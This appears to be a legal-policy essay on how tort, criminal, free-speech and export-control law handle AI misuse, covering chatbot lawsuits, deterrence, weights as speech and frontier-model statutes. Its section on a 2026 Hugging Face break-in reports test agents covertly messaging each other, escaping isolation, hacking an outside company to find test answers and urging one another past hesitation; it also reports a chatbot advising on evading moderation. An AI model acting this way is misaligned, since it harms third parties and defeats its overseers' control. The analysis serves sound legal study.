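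Many of the later suits also concerned users who had harmed themselves, but a large share now concern attacks on other people. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 30 new suits in one batch arose from a single attack, the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and its staff had discussed calling the police but decided against it. Journalists later reported that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on making a 3D-printed gun.

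The victims of a school shooting and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding the attack. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), OpenAI has moved to dismiss the case, denying that it had a psychotherapist's special duty to act when a patient threatens a particular person. The company adds that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The motion was still pending in early December 2026.

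OpenAI has taken a similar position over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of one victim says that ChatGPT helped plan the attack and that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A woman injured in the shooting has filed her own federal suit (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*). In another case, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a personalised plan for killing her husband (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

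These cases may settle whether a developer owes any duty to people its users attack. But they involve known users who had long conversations with a closed model, and people could already commit most of the crimes without AI. Whether OpenAI should have warned the police about Van Rootselaar depends on what it knew about her. That question hardly arises when a developer has released a model's weights and cannot see who uses it. In the warehouse case, a court would instead have to ask whether the developer should have expected that somebody, among everyone with access, would do this kind of thing.

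### Liability bills

Legislators have also concentrated on users, especially children. California passed a law in 2025 that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and legislators in Michigan and Florida have proposed similar rights for minors. One federal proposal, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce, would require developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", but that duty would not cover the warehouse, because it never used the model.

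The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. Congress had not enacted a general liability law for frontier developers by early December 2026. The California and New York statutes on frontier models address catastrophic misuse by third parties. They require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but state officials enforce them and victims get no new right to sue.

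Another California law of 2025 bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, the issues on which a victim of misuse is most likely to lose.

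## Criminal punishment and the protection of published knowledge

An attacker with no money has little to fear from a lawsuit but can still go to prison. Criminal law can therefore deter many people whom tort law cannot, provided the police catch enough of them. If they don't, a government may target whoever supplied the attacker with instructions or a model. In the United States, it must then contend with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

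### How a surge in crime weakens deterrence

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let p be the chance of punishment, f its severity expressed in money, and g the gain from the crime. The threat of punishment deters a person if

p × f > g.

Becker's full model uses utility rather than money, so it allows for people who enjoy taking risks. He thought many offenders did, because a higher chance of punishment seemed to deter them more than a proportionate increase in its severity.

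The chance of punishment depends partly on how many other people are committing crimes. Suppose investigators can solve 100 break-ins a year, however many there are. A would-be offender expects to gain $20,000 from a break-in and would give up $500,000 to avoid the usual sentence.

| Break-ins per year | Chance of punishment | Expected punishment | Does a break-in pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | $50,000 | No |
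| 2,500 | 4% | $20,000 | Breaks even |
| 10,000 | 1% | $5,000 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | $500 | Yes |

Each new offender slightly lowers the chance that the others will be punished. Mark Kleiman, a scholar of crime policy, called this enforcement swamping. A temporary surge in crime can become permanent, because once the chance of punishment has dropped far enough, people who would otherwise have obeyed the law also commit crimes and keep the chance low.

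To restore deterrence at 10,000 break-ins a year, the authorities would have to solve 400 cases instead of 100, or make the sentence four times as harsh. At 100,000 break-ins, with 100 still solved, the sentence would have to be 40 times as harsh. Nobody can serve more than a lifetime in prison, so the severity of the sentence, f, has a limit, much as an injurer's wealth limits damages in Shavell's model.

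Governments can also change which crimes they prioritise. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes an executive order of June 2026 that directs the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That may raise the chance that those people are punished, but without more investigators it lowers the chance for other offenders.

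The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because a single arrest can prevent many crimes. The alleged ringleader in the South Korean case broke into dozens of companies, but the police needed to catch him only once. Investigators can also use AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that after the break-in of July 2026, the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker in hours rather than days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model. The analysis reconstructed what the attacker had done but did not reveal who the attacker was.

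Faster analysis also does little about an attacker whose country refuses to extradite him. And if an attacker expects to die, as some school shooters do, no sentence will deter him, and the police have to stop him beforehand. Criminal law helps them by punishing preparation, for example through the offence of conspiracy. But conspiracy requires an agreement between people, and the law does not recognise an AI agent as a person. If someone plans an attack with an AI agent instead of an accomplice, prosecutors may have to wait until the plan has advanced far enough to count as an attempt.

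### Gaps that judges may not fill

A civil court might apply the rule for planning with an accomplice to planning with an AI agent because the two are so similar. In most legal systems, a criminal court cannot extend a rule this way against a defendant, because an act is a crime only if a law already defined it as one when it was committed.

*McBoyle v. United States* (1931) shows how strict the principle can be. A jury had convicted William McBoyle of taking a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, under a federal statute on stolen motor vehicles. The statute covered cars, lorries, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails. An aeroplane fits the statute's purpose well, since it is also something valuable that a thief can take across a state line. The Supreme Court nevertheless overturned the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that people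 deserve fair warning in ordinary language, and that the Court should not extend the statute merely because Congress would probably have used broader words if it had thought of aircraft. Congress added aircraft to the statute in 1945.

Britain had a similar experience with computers. In the 1980s Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen used other people's passwords to get into Prestel, an early online service, and reached the Duke of Edinburgh's mailbox. Britain had no law against hacking, so prosecutors charged them with forgery. The House of Lords ruled in 1988 that typing in someone's password did not make a forged document, and Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later.

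The ban on analogy causes these delays, but it also lets people find out what is illegal before they act, leaves the creation of crimes to elected legislators, and makes it harder for officials to punish people they dislike. Nazi Germany abolished the ban in 1935, letting judges punish acts that resembled an existing crime and deserved punishment according to "sound popular feeling".

The ban becomes more valuable as technology brings more people within reach of a criminal statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking. The Court warned that this reading would have criminalised "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". If judges could stretch the statute to deal with AI, they might catch hobbyists and security testers as well as criminals.

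The ban on extending criminal statutes by analogy still allows judges to apply a statute's existing words to machines its drafters never imagined, so a person who uses an AI agent to hack still commits the crime of hacking. Gaps appear where a statute requires something that is missing when AI does the work, such as a second conspirator or intent.

### A break-in that nobody intended

No one intended the Hugging Face break-in. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It reduced their safeguards to measure their full capability and tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have been working separately found a way to leave one another messages. They then got onto the internet and looked for answers to the test. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and over the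 following days obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

Nobody told the agents to break in, and doing so didn't improve their scores. Some of their written reasoning reads like a person talking himself into a crime. One agent noted that the access was "arguably unauthorized" and risky but might solve the task. Another wrote that it should not harm real systems outside the exercise, and paused. A fellow agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

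Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know either until a week after the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

OpenAI's staff had seen some warning signs. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents moving through OpenAI's network, but that the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI blocked some of the agents' routes in early July and then resumed testing. It says the leaders who handled that incident did not realise how significant the messages were.

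The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that a person who did what these agents did would probably have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But a crime normally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty mind. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system can perform the act but cannot have the guilty mind, and that it is not a legal person whom prosecutors could charge. An OpenAI employee could have a guilty mind, but there is no public evidence that any employee chose to enter Hugging Face's servers. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive sees "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. Charging OpenAI itself would not solve the problem, because a corporation's guilt usually depends on the guilt of someone who works for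 it.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a way around this. One clause of the statute covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They argue that a company may be reckless if it removes the safeguards from a model designed to exploit weaknesses while leaving it some connection to the outside. It is plausible to call this reckless, but the clause applies recklessness only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

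Their main precedent has the same limitation. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. The courts upheld his conviction although he had not meant to cause damage. But he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, inadequately, to contain its agents. To convict someone at OpenAI, a prosecutor would probably need to show that the person knew the agents were getting into outside systems and let them continue. The June alert is weak evidence of that because it concerned OpenAI's own network.

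A civil suit may test some of these points sooner. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that the agents acted "knowingly" and that staff either knew or were in "willful blindness". The group seeks an order against further unauthorised access, not damages for Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The California statute stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but it does not establish that anyone knew what the agents were doing.

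Courts have said little so far. In August 2026 a federal appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity under the hacking statute, after Perplexity's AI agents accessed customers' accounts. But those agents were acting for human users, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out, so the ruling does not show how to find intent when no person wanted the access.

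### Risky agents without intentions

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a general answer in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They warn that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using AI programs, which have no intentions in the human sense. But the law has long had ways to judge conduct without proof of what the actor intended. It can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts, or it can require reasonable care whatever the actor was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would apply such objective standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI, so that a company that replaces a human agent with a program would not owe the public less care.

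This works well for compensation, and their main examples are defamation and copyright. It is less suited to criminal law because a conviction brings public condemnation and perhaps prison, which courts mostly reserve for people who knew they were doing wrong or consciously took a serious risk.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written soon after the breach, proposes going much further. Whoever deploys a model would be liable for its actions under both criminal and civil law, as if they had acted themselves. If the crime required intent, the court would consider whether the model had it. One critic replied that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay the medical bills, but that it would be "deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Another commenter doubted that prosecutors would charge OpenAI even if a human employee had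 hacked Hugging Face. Someone answered that prosecutors could at least charge the employee, who would also lose access to the company's computers.

That answer identifies what is missing, but convicting people for a model's supposed intentions is a poor way to supply it. A better approach would be to punish a decision that people really make. Mishcon de Reya raises the possibility of an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious harm to computers, which Britain's Act of 1990 may not cover. A court would then judge the decision to run the agent with inadequate controls, and would not have to ask what the agent intended. Many American states already punish people who recklessly endanger life, so a company whose agent shut down a hospital might face charges under existing law. Nobody's life was at risk in the Hugging Face case, so there a legislature would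 have to act first. (Some scholars would also design AI agents to obey the law themselves.)

The choice between negligence and recklessness would matter a great deal. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests because a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Staff who honestly believed the models were offline may have been negligent, but they were hardly reckless.

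The problem will grow as more people run capable agents. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to match its own soon. A hobbyist could then cause a break-in without choosing to, and would have no security team to notice it. Someone who does want a rival hacked could give an agent a vague goal and deliberately avoid watching what it does. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors would first have to prove that the person strongly suspected what the agent would do.

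### Publishing dangerous knowledge

Governments can also try to stop would-be attackers from learning how to attack. Since 1999, US federal law has made it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used in a violent crime or knows that this particular student plans one. The law does not cover an author who publishes the same facts to everyone, knowing only that some unidentified reader may misuse them. The drafters had to exclude such authors because of how courts had interpreted the First Amendment.

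In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. This test suits a speaker stirring up a crowd, but it is a poor fit for a technical manual, which need not urge anyone to do anything and which a reader may pick up years later.

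*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned such a manual. A contract killer in Maryland had murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse, following many of the instructions in a book called *Hit Man*. A federal appeals court allowed the victims' families to sue the publisher, Paladin, for aiding the murders. But Paladin had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended the book to help criminals. The developer of a general-purpose model would not concede that, especially if it had trained the model to refuse such requests.

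The government went further in *United States v. Progressive* (1979) and tried to stop a publication in advance. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb, largely from public sources, for an article in a political magazine. Judge Robert Warren admitted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and a team of talented scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner, so he blocked it. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

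Computer code raised the question in a new form, because code can both explain a method and carry it out. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department refused him the export licence he needed. As Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein, because cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

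Eugene Volokh brought cases like these together in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). The term covers any speech that makes it easier for some readers to commit a crime, whether or not the author wants that. It includes chemistry textbooks, reports of security flaws and newspaper stories about how a burglar got in. Nearly all such speech has lawful uses too, and Volokh doubts that courts can reliably separate good publishers from bad ones by their motives. He would protect it, with narrow exceptions. A state could punish people who give information to a few listeners they know are probably criminals. It could also restrict material with almost no lawful use, such as stolen passwords, and even valuable information that might lead to extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague.

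### Readers who could not act on what they read

Free publication of dangerous facts may have been tolerable partly because few readers could use them to cause harm. Suppose a million people read a technical article and ten of them would like to misuse it. If 1% of such people have the skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.1. If AI models raise that share to 50%, the expected number rises to five, even though the article and the readers' motives haven't changed.

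The legal record supports a weaker version of this argument. Warren counted the difficulty of building a bomb in the magazine's favour, but still ruled against it. The judges in *Bernstein* protected source code even though they recognised that users could easily turn it into a working program. *Brandenburg* concerned persuasion, and *Rice* depended on the publisher's intent. The scarcity of skilled readers made these freedoms less dangerous, but it was seldom the stated reason for them. The usual reasons were that most readers are law-abiding and that officials might abuse a power to censor. Both still hold when more readers have the skill to cause harm.

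A court could still take the change into account under Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm. A paper on altering a virus may be safe to publish if only a few hundred specialists could use it, but not if a hundred thousand people could. However, publication might lead to a catastrophe mainly in biology, and the evidence that models supply practical skill is much weaker for laboratory work than for computing.

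It also makes more sense to restrict the model's help than to restrict the article. The article was already in libraries, and most people read it without a model and without harmful intentions. But a model will now explain it, correct the reader's mistakes and adapt the method to the equipment at hand. This is more like private tuition than publishing, and the law has long treated a tutor who knows about the pupil's criminal plans more harshly than an author.

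Comparing a model to a tutor raises the problem of intent again. A human who taught bomb-making to someone who had announced a planned attack would be breaking the federal statute of 1999. If a model gives the same lesson, the law does not treat the model as knowing anything, and its developer may not know that the conversation took place. Volokh's exception for talking to likely criminals has the same weakness. A chatbot talks to one person at a time, but it has millions of these conversations a day, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at the company knew about a particular user.

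### Whether a model's answers are speech

The developer might also argue that the lesson is protected speech. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that AI outputs should have that protection because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because developers make expressive choices when they select training data and shape a model's guardrails, much as an editor does. The digital rights group EFF adds that a chatbot's output often reflects what its user wanted to express. Lyons (2026) is slightly more cautious, concluding in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many outputs are protected.

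It would be odd if the government could ban a chatbot from criticising the president because no human wrote the sentence. The right to receive information is a good basis for protecting that criticism, whether or not a machine can speak. It gives much less support to an agent that logs in to a stranger's server, because the agent's commands, though written as text, are meant to operate a machine, not to inform a reader. An explanation of how to break in falls between the two, and the old cases about manuals are the best guide to it.

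Ayres and Balkin's warning also applies here. First Amendment law protects human speakers partly by requiring proof of a bad state of mind before the government can punish them. If courts gave AI outputs the same protection, that proof would often be impossible, and a chatbot's developer could be better protected than a person who had written the same words.

The courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In the Garcia case, the company compared its chatbot to characters in video games (Akin Gump), but the case ended without an answer. A related issue arose in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of War, where FIRE (2026) argued in a brief that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. The judge ruled for Anthropic because the government had unlawfully retaliated against it, and a court can find retaliation without deciding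 whether a model's output is speech. If FIRE is right that a developer's choice of safeguards is protected expression, a law that requires developers to add safeguards may also be open to challenge.

Users might bring the next case. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two of its models, and a start-up that relied on one of them sued, as Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. If people have a right to receive what a model writes, orders like this will need a constitutional justification.

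### Whether model weights are speech

In 2024, civil liberties groups and academics told the US government that limits on publishing the weights of AI models might violate the First Amendment, relying on *Bernstein* and later decisions about source code. Rozenshtein disagrees, arguing that programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but even an expert cannot tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights. On this view, weights mainly serve to make a computer run the model.

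On this view, the weights don't count as speech just because people can learn from them. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand one over. If that made the padlock speech, robbing a bank would be speech too, since it is an excellent way to teach bank robbery.

Rozenshtein's argument is persuasive for most releases, though researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and that use is closer to reading than he allows. He accepts two exceptions. A ban on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, and someone might release weights as a protest against regulation. The government could still win a protest case by showing that it had an important aim unrelated to suppressing the message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

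The closest recent ruling concerns guns. Defense Distributed publishes files for making firearms on a 3D printer, which, like an AI model, supplies skill that its user may lack. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), with Judge Krause writing the opinion.

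The company has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Its petition, Defense Distributed (2026), asks whether the First Amendment covers any code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expressiveness. If the stricter test stands, model weights will probably fail it more often than gun files do, because a designer can at least open a gun file and see the shape of the part.

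Even if the company won, some code could still be restricted. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Under that approach, evidence that a set of weights would make many more people capable of serious harm could help justify a restriction.

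Timing would be a harder obstacle for a government to overcome, because courts are far more suspicious of orders that prevent publication than of penalties imposed afterwards. The injunction in *Progressive* is a rare exception. For most speech this preference is sensible, because a court can punish a libel after it appears and the victim can answer it. It makes less sense for dangerous model weights, which nobody can recall once they are published.

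## Controls built for a few states, laboratories and developers

Some harms are too serious to leave to punishment afterwards, so governments try to control who can get the means of causing them. In *Innovation's Darker Future* (2010), Benjamin Wittes, who studies law and national security at the Brookings Institution, asked what would happen to such controls as those means spread from states to individuals. The paper opens with an imagined attack in 2025. A graduate student recreates the smallpox virus with ordinary laboratory equipment, infects himself and mixes with as many people as he can. No state has helped him, and the authorities cannot tell whether a government, a group or one person was responsible.

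Governments used to face few strategic threats besides one another, so they could treat individuals as citizens or, at worst, as criminals. The US Constitution makes Congress and the president responsible for national security, on the assumption that they have the tools to provide it. Armies, borders and treaties work reasonably well against a few hostile states, but much less well against people whom nobody can identify, working with equipment that the government neither owns nor controls.

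### Guns, uranium and genes

American law has treated dangerous technologies in very different ways. The founders knew that guns made robbery and murder easier, but they valued guns as a defence against federal power and wrote a right to bear arms into the Constitution. The government went to the other extreme with nuclear weapons. It directed the research, kept the results secret, controlled the materials and allowed nobody else to make a bomb.

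Wittes argued that biotechnology fits neither pattern. A misused pathogen might kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, which is a reason for strict control. But scientists developed the technology in the open, its materials are neither scarce nor expensive, and nearly everyone uses it for good purposes. Research that shows how to cure a disease may also show how to cause one, so a government that suppressed it would give up part of its own defence.

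Frontier AI partly resembles nuclear technology and partly resembles biotechnology. Training a leading model takes thousands of scarce chips and a lot of money, which makes it a little like enriching uranium. Running a copy of the finished model takes far less, and most users have lawful aims, so using a model is closer to biotechnology. Lawmakers who compare AI to nuclear technology may therefore write sensible rules for the companies that train models, but those rules may do little about the people who download the models.

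### Security in private hands

Wittes reviewed the measures a frightened government might take, including bans on research, censorship of scientific papers, and licences for genetic work. He thought the most promising were licensing and monitoring the machines that make DNA, but he expected determined attackers to get round both.

He also predicted that American judges would uphold restrictions that seemed likely to work and strike down those that didn't. If he was right, a control can lose its legal support as a technology spreads. Judges often ask whether a restriction on constitutional rights is narrowly tailored to an important aim, or whether a milder measure would be enough. A restriction that attackers can easily evade will do badly on these tests, even though the danger has grown.

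Since no measure looked both effective and clearly constitutional, Wittes expected responsibility for security to pass gradually to companies, universities and individual researchers, with the government mostly funding and coordinating their work. He didn't expect a court to announce the change or anyone to amend the Constitution. He disliked the prospect but saw some hope in it, because as skills spread, more people can also help with defense, and defenders vastly outnumber attackers.

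Wittes and Blum (2015), in *The Future of Violence*, extended the argument to computer networks and robots. They described a world of "many-to-many threats and defenses", in which the old bargain between citizens and the state may stop making sense. People gave up some liberty to a government that could protect them, and it is unclear what they should give up to one that can't. According to Pringle's review in a US Air Force journal, the book defends bulk collection of data about communications and suggests that people may come to fear one another more than they fear their government. The book also suggests that shared vulnerability could make states cooperate more. Pringle thinks Wittes and Blum trust international law too much.

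The forecast about private security has largely come true in computing. Anthropic decides which accounts look criminal and closes them. Hugging Face investigated its own break-in, and OpenAI's staff decided whether to tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar's messages. But the US government has hardly retreated to coordinating other people's efforts. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two models.

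Nobody is known to have carried out an attack like the student's. Wittes wrote that if the world reached 2025 without one, the reason would be attackers' lack of imagination and technical sophistication. An AI model can supply ideas more easily than laboratory skill, so the lack of technical sophistication has probably weakened less as a barrier than the lack of imagination.

### Counting material and registering laboratories

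Nuclear controls show that a system can work well when there are few suppliers. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either normally takes a large plant that is hard to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons must account to the agency for their nuclear material, and its inspectors check the accounts. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven countries that exported nuclear technology began to agree on common rules for selling it.

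Inspectors who watch nuclear plants do not need to know who has read about bomb design. That is partly why the hydrogen bomb article in the *Progressive* case mattered so little. Inspection would be much harder if people could make plutonium from things they already had at home.

The controls on pathogens had to change as more people became capable of using pathogens. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was about states because, Wittes writes, the idea of anyone else developing a significant biological weapon was science fiction at the time. Congress extended the convention's prohibitions to private individuals in the United States only in 1989. Even after that, Larry Wayne Harris, a member of the Aryan Nations, bought plague bacteria by writing to a supplier on the letterhead of an invented laboratory. The authorities caught him because a worried employee of the supplier called a government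 health agency.

In 2001 someone posted anthrax to several addresses in the United States and killed five people. The next year Congress required anyone who keeps, uses or transfers certain listed pathogens to register with the government. Applicants also have to pass an FBI check. By September 2009 the FBI had checked 32,742 people and restricted 208 of them, or about 0.6%. (Wittes gives the rate as six thousandths of one per cent, which is a hundred times too low.)

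Here the law did respond to a larger set of capable actors, but only after three decades and a fatal attack. The register works best against people who obtain a pathogen from a laboratory that already has it, and less well against people who can build one. In 2002, the year of the new law, researchers in New York announced that they had made poliovirus from mail-order pieces of DNA. DNA companies have since begun to screen their orders, which moves the control to another small group of suppliers.

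Wittes thought the United States had plenty of laws against biological attacks, and he found it hard to imagine someone assembling a biological arsenal without breaking several. But he worried that none of them would do much to stop or identify a committed attacker, especially one living abroad.

### What may cross a border

Export controls restrict what people may send abroad, but they usually exempt information that is already public. The main US regulations on commercial exports, for example, do not cover most published technology and software. This was reasonable when machines, materials and know-how in company files were scarce. A foreign government could read a published paper anyway, but it would still need an industry to use it.

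The exemption for published material looks stranger when the material is an AI model that can do much of the work for its user. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not apply to published weights, so a company would have needed a licence to send its model to one customer in a restricted country, but not to put the same model on the internet for everybody. In May 2025, before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

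Regulators can narrow the exemption. Since 2020 the same regulations have covered certain computer files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun, even if someone has posted them online. The reasoning would carry over fairly easily to an AI model that performed a dangerous task for an unskilled user, except that a general-purpose model, unlike a gun file, also does thousands of harmless things.

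Private attackers are also a problem for international law. A state is responsible for what its officials do and for what private people do under its direction or control. When private people act on their own, the state is usually responsible only for its own failures, such as knowingly letting them use its territory to harm another state.

The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 shows how a victim can prove that a state knew of an attack from its territory. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain couldn't show who laid them, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because Albania had watched the channel so closely that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge. This inference depends on the attack being easy to notice. If a resident uses an AI agent to attack a foreign company from a bedroom, the government probably doesn't know, and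 a government that does know can plausibly deny it.

### Resolution 1540

In April 2004 the UN Security Council tried to regulate private actors through the governments with authority over them. Investigators had recently exposed the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who supplied uranium-enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The network used private middlemen and workshops in several countries, and some of them broke no local law.

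Resolution 1540 forbids every UN member to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each member must also pass and enforce laws against private people making, acquiring or using such weapons, and must control related materials through accounting, physical security, border checks and export rules. The Security Council used its power to bind all members at once, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. Some governments criticised this as legislating for the world.

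The resolution obliges every country to outlaw the trade, which closes a gap that traffickers could exploit. But it leaves each government to decide which measures are "appropriate" and "effective". A committee collects national reports and arranges help for states that ask for it, but it has no power to punish a state that doesn't enforce its law.

The resolution also relies on officials having something to lock up or intercept. The "related materials" are those that treaties and other international arrangements cover or that governments have put on their control lists. A general-purpose AI model would not normally be among them, even if it gave good advice on making a weapon. Nor does the resolution cover computer attacks, where AI has so far increased individuals' capabilities the most.

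### Whom the AI statutes cover

California, New York and the European Union have chosen to regulate the developers of the most advanced models. All three use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law covers a model or its developer. Lawmakers measure this computation in operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

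Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model by the time it is released, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The fines also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model and ignored its duties would face none under the statute, although employees it retaliated against for reporting a danger could sue.

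The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two thresholds as California's law and much the same duties, but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This is a form of registration rather than a licence, because no official has to approve the model. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

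The EU's test is more flexible. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced by activeMind.legal), a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the factors it considers, including the model's size, its training data and the computation used.

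| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments | The same, plus a filed disclosure statement | Notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect it against theft |
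| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force and enforceable |

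### What is in force

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed this important protection.

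The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers the Commission gained on that date. The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines. Companies have until August 2027 to make models already on the market before August 2025 comply.

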